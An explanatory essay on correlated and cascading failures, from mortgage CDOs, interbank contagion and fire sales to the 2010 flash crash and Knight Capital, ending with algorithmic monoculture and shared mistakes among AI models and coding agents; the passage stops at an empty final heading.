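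Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year, and the lender recovers nothing from a loan that defaults. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 2 in 100 million.

Now suppose the default rate depends on the economy. It is 3% in nine years out of ten and 23% in the tenth, so the average is still 5%. The chance that more than 20 loans default is about 72% in a bad year and therefore about 7% overall, more than three million times higher than before. No borrower's default causes another's in this example, so λ is zero and the whole difference comes from the common cause.

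An analyst could easily miss the correlation between defaults, because ten years of records have a 35% chance of containing no bad year. Without a bad year, the records would show a default rate of about 3% and no sign of correlation, and the analyst would estimate the chance of a loss on the senior tranche at about 2 in a trillion. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, so the real records were short and came mostly from years of rising house prices.

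The senior tranche in this example is still a reasonable investment, because even in a bad year it loses only 4.5% of its value on average. Much larger losses came from repeating the process. Bankers took the hard-to-sell middle tranches from many pools and divided them into new senior and junior claims, creating a CDO of CDOs, or *CDO-squared*.

Suppose the middle tranche of each pool absorbs the 11th to the 20th default. A banker combines the middle tranches of 40 such pools and sells a new senior claim that loses money only after half their combined value is lost. If the pools had bad years independently, the senior claim would lose money only when more than half of them had one at the same time, which practically never happens. If instead all 40 pools depend on the same house prices, they have their bad years together. The senior claim then looks safe in nine years out of ten, but in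 the tenth the middle tranches lose about 94% of their value and the senior claim loses about 88%.

Coval and colleagues showed that this second step is fragile even when defaults in different pools are uncorrelated. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, with a 5% chance of default over five years and moderate correlation within each pool. When they doubled the chance of default to 10%, the senior tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01% of their expected payoff, but a CDO-squared tranche originally rated AAA lost half. By 2006, CDOs built from other such securities made up 55% of the market by value, up from 2.6% in 1998.

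### The Gaussian copula and the ratings

To rate a tranche, an agency must estimate how likely it is that many loans will default together. *On Default Correlation* (Li, 1999) proposed calculating this with a *copula*, a formula that combines the probabilities of individual events into a probability for all of them together. The Gaussian copula, which uses the bell curve, became the standard version. For the pool of 100 loans, it works as follows.

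1. A computer draws a random score for each loan from a bell curve.
2. A loan defaults if its score falls in the lowest 5% of the curve.
3. Each score combines an element that all loans share, such as the state of the economy, with an element of the loan's own luck.
4. The computer repeats the draw many times and counts how often more than 20 loans default.

In its simplest form, the score is √ρ × (shared element) + √(1 − ρ) × (own luck), where ρ is the correlation between any two scores. When ρ = 0, the answer is again 2 in 100 million.

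| Correlation between scores (ρ) | Chance that more than 20 of 100 loans default |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000002% |
| 0.1 | about 0.6% |
| 0.2 | about 2.5% |
| 0.3 | about 4.4% |

*Valuing CDOs with the Gaussian Copula* recounts how journalists widely blamed this formula for the crisis. That blame is only partly fair, because the formula accounts for correlation and shows a high risk of large losses if ρ is high enough. But its whole estimate of extreme losses depends on ρ, which nobody can observe directly and which looks low in calm years.

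Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's all offered rating software based on versions of the copula, so an investor who compared two agencies' ratings learned less than they would have from two independent opinions. The assumptions about house prices were just as important. In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen to its mortgage model if house prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. Fitch replied that the models "would break down completely".

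Rating agencies and banks also had financial reasons not to question the ratings. The issuers of these securities paid for the ratings, and regulators let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. American regulators later found a message in which a rating analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk. The shared model helped to hide the danger, but a better formula would not have removed the incentive to choose inputs that produced high ratings.

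The ratings turned out to be badly wrong. By Fitch's figures for corporate bonds, an AAA rating implied a 0.19% chance of default within ten years. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs built from mortgages and other consumer debt. Of 30 such AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 fell to "junk" (speculative grade). BBB, a lower rating, implied a 3.74% chance of default. An index of 20 BBB mortgage securities from early 2007 once traded at 98 cents on the dollar, but by August 2008 it had fallen to about 5 cents.

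A downgraded security may never default, and prices in August 2008 partly reflected panic. But even if panic explains half of the fall in prices, the rest is far more than a 3.74% chance of default could justify.

Pooling had also changed when the losses would come. A company can fail in a good year because of its own mistakes, but in a large pool such individual failures average out, leaving mainly the risk of a general downturn. Coval and colleagues compare senior tranches to catastrophe bonds that fail only in an economic disaster. The banks that held these tranches therefore took their losses together, when they had few other resources to absorb them.

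### When links between banks absorb a loss

Banks can protect themselves against cash shortages by holding claims on one another. Allen and Gale (2000), in *Financial Contagion*, describe four regions. Many depositors want their money early in two of them and few do in the other two, but nobody knows in advance which regions will be which. If banks keep deposits with banks in other regions, those that run short can draw on those with cash to spare.

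This works as long as the system as a whole has enough cash. If it doesn't, banks withdraw their deposits from one another to avoid selling long-term investments at a loss. These withdrawals cancel out, so they create no new cash. The troubled region's banks may then fail, and other regions' deposits there lose value. Each region takes only a small loss if every region has deposits in all the others, but if each has deposits in only one neighbour, a single region takes the full loss and may fail too, passing the crisis on.

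Dense links look safer in this account. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, show that this holds only up to a certain size of loss. In their model, each bank must pay depositors and other senior creditors before it repays other banks. The critical loss is

ε* = n × s,

where *n* is the number of banks and *s* is the spare cash each has after paying its senior creditors.

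Suppose ten banks have $10 million to spare each, so ε* is $100 million, and each owes other banks more than this. One bank then loses $75 million. Its spare cash covers $10 million, and the remaining $65 million falls on the banks that lent to it. If all nine others are its lenders, each loses about $7 million and survives. If the banks instead borrow in a ring, each from only one other, the first bank's lender absorbs $10 million and passes on $55 million to its own lender. Seven banks fail, including the first, before the loss is fully absorbed.

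| Ten banks, each with $10 million to spare | Failures after a $75 million loss | Failures after a $120 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Every bank owes every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 5 | 5 |

With a loss of $120 million, full linkage goes from the safest arrangement to one of the two worst, because the loss exceeds what the ten banks can absorb together and the links spread it to all of them. Separate groups save five banks, but the failed bank's depositors and other senior creditors then lose $70 million, compared with $20 million if all ten banks are linked.

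Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, call such systems "robust-yet-fragile" and warn that having survived large shocks is not a reliable guide to the future. The fully linked system in the table loses only one bank to the $75 million shock, so it would look very sound afterwards.

When a common cause hits several banks at once, the loss threshold for each bank is lower. Acemoglu and colleagues divide ε* by the number of banks hit. In the example, a loss of just over $25 million at each of four banks is enough to bring down all ten. Mortgage losses hit many banks together, so this part of the theory may matter more for 2008 than the case of a single failing bank.

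### How far losses travel through debts alone

The theory shows what could happen if debts between banks are large enough. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) assesses how likely that is by comparing a network of banks to the same banks with no links between them. It also derives a limit on the damage one bank can do, using only that bank's balance sheet.

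For 50 large European banks, assets outside the banking network averaged 24.9 times net worth, and about 15% of debts were to other financial institutions. If a bank with a net worth of $1 billion lost all $24.9 billion of such assets, its losses would exceed its net worth by $23.9 billion. Other banks would bear about 15% of that, or $3.6 billion, and depositors and other creditors would bear the rest. Glasserman and Young's average, calculated bank by bank, is slightly lower, at 3.2 times the failed bank's net worth. A typical bank's failure therefore cannot topple a group of banks whose combined net worth is more than 3.2 times its own, unless the loss also spreads in some other way.

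They also considered one of Europe's five largest banks bringing down two others in the top 50. Unless those two were near the bottom of the list, they were more likely to fail from their own losses.

Glasserman and Young disagree with Acemoglu and colleagues partly because they make different assumptions about the order in which a failing bank's creditors are paid. Glasserman and Young assume that creditors share the loss in proportion to what they are owed, so most of it falls outside the banking network. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that other banks are paid last, so those banks absorb losses before depositors do and more of them fail. The right assumption varies by country and type of debt. Glasserman and Young object that both banks and outsiders hold bank debt, so the type of lender is a poor guide to who gets paid first.

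In *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, Upper (2011) reviewed over 15 studies that simulated bank failures, mostly with national data. He knew of no bank that had ever failed because of losses on loans to other banks, although the collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 came close to causing such a failure. Most banking crises had begun with shocks that hit several banks at once.

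Governments often intervene before a failure can spread, so this record is less reassuring than it looks. Almost three quarters of the 104 bank failures in one earlier study involved some kind of rescue. The simulations are meant to estimate what would happen without one. In their worst cases, one bank's failure brought down others holding 16% of banking assets in Italy and Britain and 20% in Belgium. In Germany, the share was about three quarters without the guarantees that protected many of its banks and 15% with them.

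The results depend heavily on the method. One study of Sweden's four major banks found that the failure of one would not cause any of the others to fail, while another found contagion in about half of the cases in which one of them failed. Few of the models allow banks to change their behaviour in a crisis, so most leave out the harm banks can do by selling assets or refusing to lend, as they did in 2008.

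### Fire sales and funding runs

A *fire sale* is a hurried sale at a low price, and it can spread losses between banks that owe each other nothing.

1. A bank that has borrowed most of the money it invests suffers a loss.
2. To bring its debts back into line with its remaining capital, it sells assets.
3. The sales push down the market price.
4. Other banks that hold the same assets have to value them at the new price, so they suffer losses too.
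5. They sell as well, and the price falls further.

How far losses spread depends largely on how much banks have borrowed. Suppose banks hold $20 of assets for every dollar of their own capital and want to keep that ratio. After losing $1, they must hold $20 less in assets. The loss itself accounts for $1, so they have to sell $19 of assets. If each dollar of sales reduces the value of what banks still hold by 2.5 cents, those sales cause a further loss of 47.5 cents, which forces more sales. The propagation ratio λ, measured in dollars of loss, is 0.475, and the total loss is 1/(1 − 0.475), or about $1.90.

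If buyers are scarce and each dollar of sales costs banks 5 cents, λ rises to 0.95 and the total loss to $20. Above about 5.3 cents, each round is larger than the last until someone intervenes or the banks have nothing left to sell. If banks hold only $10 of assets per dollar of capital, they need to sell $9 for each dollar lost. Even at 5 cents, the total loss is then about $1.80, which is a strong argument for making banks hold more capital.

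A *funding run* occurs when lenders refuse to renew a bank's short-term loans. Before the crisis, many banks had financed long-term investments with loans they had to renew every few days or weeks. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young note that large institutions had increased their reliance on short-term funding, while some banks' capital had become extremely thin. A bank that loses this funding must find cash quickly, so it calls in its own loans to other banks, which then do the same. A run can also force a fire sale, and the falling prices give lenders another reason not to renew their loans.

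In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), the economist Andrew Haldane and the ecologist Robert May compare these routes. In their simplified banking system, taken from *Systemic risk* (May and Arinaminpathy, 2009), a failed bank's lenders divide its losses among themselves, so the shock to each bank weakens with every step. They find that losses from falling prices instead grow as more banks fail, and that runs do not weaken as loan losses do. If ten lenders share a $100 million loss equally, each loses only $10 million. But if a bank calls in $100 million of loans, its borrowers must find the whole sum and may do so by calling in $100 million of their own loans.

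Fear alone can start a run on a bank, so debts between banks can matter even if the lenders could have absorbed the losses. Upper describes a study of the failure of an Indian cooperative bank, which found that depositors withdrew more from banks that had lent more to the failed one.

The best available clue to the size of this amplification in the crisis comes from *counterparty credit losses*, which firms suffer when the other party to a financial contract becomes less able to pay. Glasserman and Young cite a finding by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, that about a third of these losses came from actual defaults and the rest from falls in market value as defaults became more likely. Total losses were about three times the losses from defaults.

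That figure is an imprecise measure of amplification. Some of the fall in value reflected correct forecasts of mortgage losses that would have happened without any fire sale. On the other hand, some of the defaults were themselves knock-on failures, and the figure leaves out the jobs and output that the crisis destroyed. An amplification factor for the whole crisis would be hard even to define, because falling house prices hit most large banks directly and no record separates those losses from the ones caused by other banks' sales.

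The cascade spread even though investors had months to react after the first downgrades. A bank that sold early protected itself but lowered prices for the rest. Governments contained the damage by rescuing almost every important institution that was about to fail, with Lehman Brothers the main exception. Upper notes that it was still unclear exactly how the effects of Lehman's bankruptcy spread, though one explanation is a run in the market for *repos*, short-term loans backed by securities.

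### Lessons from ecology and for software

Haldane and May drew on an older debate about nature. Until the 1970s, many ecologists believed that an ecosystem with more links between its species was more stable. May showed that a large ecosystem with random links becomes unstable when

m × α² > 1,

where *m* is the average number of links per species and α is their average strength. With a strength of 0.4, four links per species give 0.64, which is stable, but nine give 1.44, which is not. Ecologists then looked for the structures that let complicated ecosystems survive anyway. One candidate is division into loosely connected groups, which Haldane and May also recommend for banking. They add that the largest and best-connected banks should hold the most capital, just as doctors can slow an epidemic by concentrating on the people who infect the most others.

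Haldane and May acknowledge that financial systems differ from ecosystems. Existing ecosystems have survived a long process of selection, whereas modern finance is recent and governments protect banks they consider too big to fail. In finance, they write, evolution has often meant "survival of the fattest rather than the fittest". Depositors and lenders also flee when they read that a collapse is coming, which animals in a food web don't do. In Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, the physicist Neil Johnson wanted rigorous statistical tests before anyone based policy on such simple models. The economist Thomas Lux was more sympathetic and considered existing knowledge of networks essential for studying banks.

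The lesson of the failed mortgage ratings applies fairly directly to automated decisions. Organisations whose models were trained on data from the same calm years are likely to make the same mistakes when conditions change, and comparing the models won't reveal a weakness they share. The warning about diversification also applies, because banks that spread their investments in the same way became more alike.

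The cascade among banks carries over less well to software. A bank's fire sale reduces the value of its rivals' assets and can force them to sell. When CrowdStrike's update crashed Delta's computers, Delta's crash did not reduce the value of United's computers or force United to switch any of them off. Banks also hold one another's debts, while firms don't usually hold claims on one another's computers. Most software failures harm others by interrupting a service, and a customer with another supplier can often avoid much of that harm.

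Some technical failures resemble a fire sale because each part protects itself in a way that harms something all the parts need. Spain's power plants did this when they disconnected from the grid. Automated trading is the closest match, since trading programs react to prices that other programs' sales have just lowered.

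## Automated trading: August 2007, the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

The fire sales of the financial crisis took months. Trading programs can drive prices down in a similar way within minutes, because they react to one another's sales without waiting for a person to approve each trade. Speed, similar positions and borrowed money all contribute to the damage. In August 2007 losses spread among hedge funds over several days, and in May 2010 they spread across the American stock market in minutes. In 2012 a software error ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in 45 minutes, but its losses hardly spread.

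### Hedge funds with the same positions

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful *quantitative* hedge funds, which choose shares with computer models, suffered record losses. Most were *market-neutral*, meaning they bought some shares and bet against others for the same amount, so a general rise or fall in the market would hardly affect them. They had not invested in subprime mortgages.

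Such funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, reconstructed the week by simulating one simple strategy. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, so it profits when prices swing back. Its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006, before trading costs, as more funds competed for the same profits. Funds typically borrowed to make up for such declines. By 2006, a fund needed almost $8 of positions for every dollar of its own capital to earn what $2 of positions had earned in 1998.

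| August 2007 | Simulated return with $2 of positions per dollar of capital | Simulated return with $8 | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Khandani and Lo infer that a fund or a bank's trading desk had to close a large market-neutral portfolio quickly, probably to cover losses on mortgages and other credit. It sold the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and bought back the shares it had bet against, which raised their prices. Funds with similar positions lost money on both groups of shares and cut their own positions, causing further losses.

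Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this account, because prices would probably not have recovered so fast if the shares had become worth less. Based on the sum of its daily returns, a simulated fund with $8 of positions per dollar of capital lost 1.7% over the week if it kept them all, but 25% if it sold them all on Thursday evening. Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because they had no access to the funds' records. Still, the simulated losses are in line with the 5% to 30% that the press reported for real funds that month.

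Their follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, uses records of individual trades to date the selling more precisely. It identifies one burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and another on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. It also suggests that from 8 August, firms that normally buy when others sell withdrew much of their money.

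The funds resembled one another partly because they had looked for patterns in the same historical data and partly because many used the same few commercial programs to measure risk. These programs were a shared component, but the funds could lose money together without any of the programs failing. If Khandani and Lo are right, this was a cascade, because losses on mortgages spread to funds that owned no mortgages.

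The same simulated strategy showed no comparable distress when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, also after forced sales. Khandani and Lo suggest three possible reasons, none of which depends on how fast computers trade: fewer firms then combined the two kinds of trading, market-neutral funds had less money, and those funds borrowed less.

### How one sale triggers the next

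Trading programs can fall into the same loop as banks in a fire sale, where each sale lowers the price and triggers more sales. Some of these sales come from *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell if the price drops below a certain level, so even investors who haven't borrowed may end up selling. Buyers may also withdraw when the price falls fast, and each later sale then lowers the price by more.

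Here λ is the fall in price that each sale causes, multiplied by the further sales that each fall triggers. Suppose selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by 0.1%, and a fall of 0.1% triggers the sale of another 600. Then λ is 0.6. Total sales reach 2,500 contracts, including the first 1,000, and the price falls by 0.25%.

Now suppose some buyers withdraw, so that selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by 0.15%. λ rises to 0.9, total sales rise to 10,000 contracts and the price falls by 1.5%, six times as much as before. If selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by 0.2%, λ is 1.2 and each round of selling is larger than the last.

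### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek government debt. The steepest part of the fall began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) is an edited summary of the investigation by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

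At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier large sale, the company had sold partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the company sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

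Some of the first buyers were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and hold little at any moment. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Their trading also raised the total volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster, even though much of that volume came from traders passing contracts to one another. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares, which pushed share prices down too.

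In the 15 seconds to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%. By then, unfilled buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

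The mutual fund's program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes. That was more than twice as fast as before, yet prices were rising quickly. The size of the order therefore can't explain the fall by itself, and the supply of buyers mattered at least as much.

Trading in individual shares had not yet reached its worst point. Many firms that usually stood ready to trade had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check for faulty data or bad news they had missed. Each firm had good reason to do this, but when many stopped at once, they removed buyers while investors' stop-loss orders kept arriving. Like the Spanish power plants that disconnected from the grid, the firms protected themselves in a way that made conditions worse for everyone else.

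Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000 because the only quotes left were placeholders, set far from the market price to meet a formal duty to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, and most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The main indices closed about 3% down on the day, a smaller loss than the one just before the plunge.

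An amplification factor would mean little here, because whoever sold too cheaply lost roughly what the buyer gained.

### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The later journal version, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is more cautious about causes. It covers every regular E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 6 May and the previous three days. It classifies 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders.

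These 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. As the price fell, the statistical relationship between their holdings and price changes was much the same as on the previous days.

High-frequency traders behaved normally, but this is only partly reassuring because they were normally quick to take the last good offers to buy. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of all sales that accepted a waiting buyer's price, but 55% of those just before the price dropped. This does little harm when there are billions of dollars of buy orders, but it can help to empty a market that has only $58 million of them left.

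However, the 2,000 contracts that high-frequency traders sold are few compared with longer-term investors' net sales of about 30,000 in the 13 minutes to 2:45. The evidence fits the earlier conclusion that high-frequency traders amplified a fall that others had started. Researchers still disagree about the mutual fund's role in the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the data company Nanex thinks the fund's program only waited for buyers to accept its offers, while another study found that half of the program's orders were to sell immediately.

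### How a pause lowers λ

During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. This stopped sales from triggering more sales and gave buyers a chance to return. The exchange then reopened with an auction that set a single starting price.

In the numerical example, suppose λ has reached 1.2 and programs are about to sell 2,000 contracts. Without a pause, the next two rounds of sales would be 2,400 and 2,880 contracts, and later rounds would be larger still. If a pause attracts enough buyers that selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by only 0.05%, λ falls to 0.3 and total sales, including the first 2,000, come to about 2,860 contracts.

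CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that the futures stopped falling when trading paused, while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling steeply. CME was defending its own mechanism, and the price might have turned then anyway. But the comparison is useful because the two markets had moved almost together until then. The exchange's pause worked partly because it stopped both buyers and sellers. The trading firms' own pauses had done harm because they removed buyers and left the sellers in place.

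None of the existing market-wide halts took effect that day. In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes, across all American markets, if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. It extended the rule to about a thousand large companies in September.

The *limit up-limit down* system now prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. SIFMA (2020), the securities industry's trade association, explains that the band is 5%, 10% or 20% on either side of the average for most shares and wider for very cheap ones, and that it doubles around the opening and close. If the price does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in the share halts for five minutes. The band blocks trades at absurd prices, so exchanges have fewer to cancel.

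A trading halt works best when buyers are willing to return. If a company has really lost half its value, a halt only delays the fall in its share price. A halt would probably have done little for the hedge funds in 2007 either, because a fund that had to reduce its borrowing would still have had to sell five minutes later.

### Why Knight Capital's error stayed at Knight

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm prepared its order-routing software for a new trading programme that started on 1 August 2012. Knight installed the new code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on.

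The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested the rest. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of other shares, and it lost over $460 million.

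Staff had received 97 automatic emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in about a second.

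The error did affect prices. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

The SEC doesn't explain why the damage went no further, but its figures suggest several reasons. The faulty code was Knight's own, so no other firm had the same fault. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales nearly cancelled out, leaving net purchases of about $350 million across the market, compared with the mutual fund's $4.1 billion of sales in 2010. Most of the loss fell on Knight, while many of the traders on the other side gained. Those traders had no need to sell in response, so λ was close to zero. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy. The rescue spared the firms Knight owed money any losses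 its failure would have caused.

### What speed adds

Speed increased Knight's own loss, which averaged about $10 million for every minute the server kept running. Whether speed also makes a cascade larger depends on whether it changes λ. If λ stays the same, faster trading leads to the same total sales but leaves less time to stop them.

But λ can also rise when selling is faster, because new buyers need time to arrive. In the numerical example, selling 1,000 contracts over an hour might lower the price by 0.1%, while selling them within a minute might lower it by 0.2%. That alone would raise λ from 0.6 to 1.2 and turn a cascade that dies out into one that grows. The flash crash fits this explanation, although the market was already under strain that afternoon.

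Fast programs also helped prices recover within minutes, once buyers returned. The slower cascade of 2007 did more lasting harm to the funds caught in it, because many had borrowed too much to wait for Friday's rebound.

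## AI models as shared decision-makers: do they fail together?

Knight Capital's error stayed at Knight partly because no other firm ran the same faulty code. Firms that leave decisions to the same AI model share any faults in it. Even firms that choose different models may get similar answers, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Shared errors are harder to notice than a crash, because the software keeps running while many organisations make the same bad decision.

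### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a shared algorithm improves decisions under normal conditions but fails for everyone at once in rare, adverse ones. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can also make decisions worse under normal conditions.

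In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that a vendor offers to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

Suppose three candidates, Ana, Ben and Carl, are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A good ranking puts them in that order, while a bad one puts Ana last, behind Ben and Carl. A firm's own ranking is bad 20% of the time, and the vendor's is bad 6% of the time.

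If both firms use the vendor's ranking, both miss Ana when that ranking is bad, which happens 6% of the time. If each firm makes its own ranking, both miss her only when both rankings are bad, which happens 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. When only one firm misses her, the other hires her. Still, each firm does better with the vendor's ranking, whatever its rival does.

| Average value of the person a firm hires | Rival makes its own ranking | Rival uses the vendor's |
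|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own ranking | 7.30 | 7.09 |
| Firm uses the vendor's | 7.79 | 7.20 |

Both firms therefore choose the vendor and get 7.20 each instead of 7.30. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer because all the drivers take it.

Correlated rankings lower the firms' average result, because a second, independent ranking gives the firms another chance to find a candidate the first one missed. In the earlier examples of common-cause failure, correlation left the average unchanged.

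The effect of sharing a ranking depends on the assumptions. If the vendor's ranking were bad less than 4% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, sharing makes the result about 4% worse. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

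Later research also suggests that employers as a group lose little. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems "to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest when firms are free to refuse the shared tool. Its simulations include a shared score that averages every firm's own estimate, which keeps the independent information that an ordinary shared ranking discards. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms can do much better if they consider their rivals' choices instead of just following the ranking.

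### When every employer rejects the same person

A small loss for employers can still be serious for an applicant like Ana, who has nowhere else to go if both firms overlook her. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this problem *outcome homogenisation*, meaning that the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the failures were independent).

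The expected share is the product of the systems' separate failure rates, so an H of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. When both firms make their own rankings, H is 4%/(20% × 20%) = 1. When both use the vendor's, H is 6%/(6% × 6%), or about 17.

When there are more applicants than jobs, some people will be rejected everywhere even if every decision is fair. Human managers can also share prejudices. But companies differ in what they need and how biased they are, so applicants get several different chances. A shared software vendor can remove some of that variety. Bommasani and colleagues cite the hiring-software company HireVue, which had 700 corporate customers, including over 30% of the 100 largest American companies.

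Researchers tested whether sharing training data makes systems fail the same people. Using American census records, they trained separate models to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In some trials they trained all three models on the same people's records, and in others they trained each model on records of different people from the same survey.

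Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, though there were exceptions. In a similar test on German credit records, the models' error rates were almost identical whether or not they shared records, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference in shared failures. In the census data, comparing racial groups would also have missed most of the overlap, because H was close to 1 for groups but higher for individuals.

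The results for shared *foundation models*, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues built systems to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Contrary to their prediction, systems built on the same foundation model had fewer failures in common than systems trained only on the photographs. They suspect that the foundation model's broader training kept the systems from learning the quirks of that one set of photographs.

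With text, the extent to which systems failed together depended on how the foundation model was adapted. Systems that left the model unchanged and trained only a final layer on top shared the most failures. Another method left 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged, yet its results were about as homogeneous as those from a method that adjusted them all. The amount of software two firms share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail the same people. These tests used much smaller models than today's and did not follow real applicants from one employer to another.

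### Programs written separately, with the same mistakes

Engineers have long tried to avoid shared flaws through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. This works best if the teams' mistakes are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they are in a 1986 experiment, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats.

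In the original experiment, 27 programmers at two universities worked separately, each writing a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 checks before undergoing a million random tests. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused the majority of these joint failures.

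Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which use an AI model to write and test software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 checks. In the million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same if the points form a fairly even triangle. But if the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, while the smallest circle that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Some other errors occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure angles.

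Using different agents gave little protection against shared failures. Of the pairs of faulty programs written by the same agent, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) written by different agents.

Ron and colleagues still recommend N-version programming, because letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. This gain came mainly from outvoting mistakes that only one program made. Their counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on these inputs if at least two of its members do, which is true of 31% of possible groups. A single program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of failing on them, so voting made this shared failure only about a sixth less likely.

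The worst program, by contrast, was the only one to fail on 10,469 inputs, so the other two members of any group outvoted it. Removing those failures accounts for about 85% of the improvement. Voting protects well against one unreliable program but poorly against a mistake that many programs share.

### Hard questions and shared flaws

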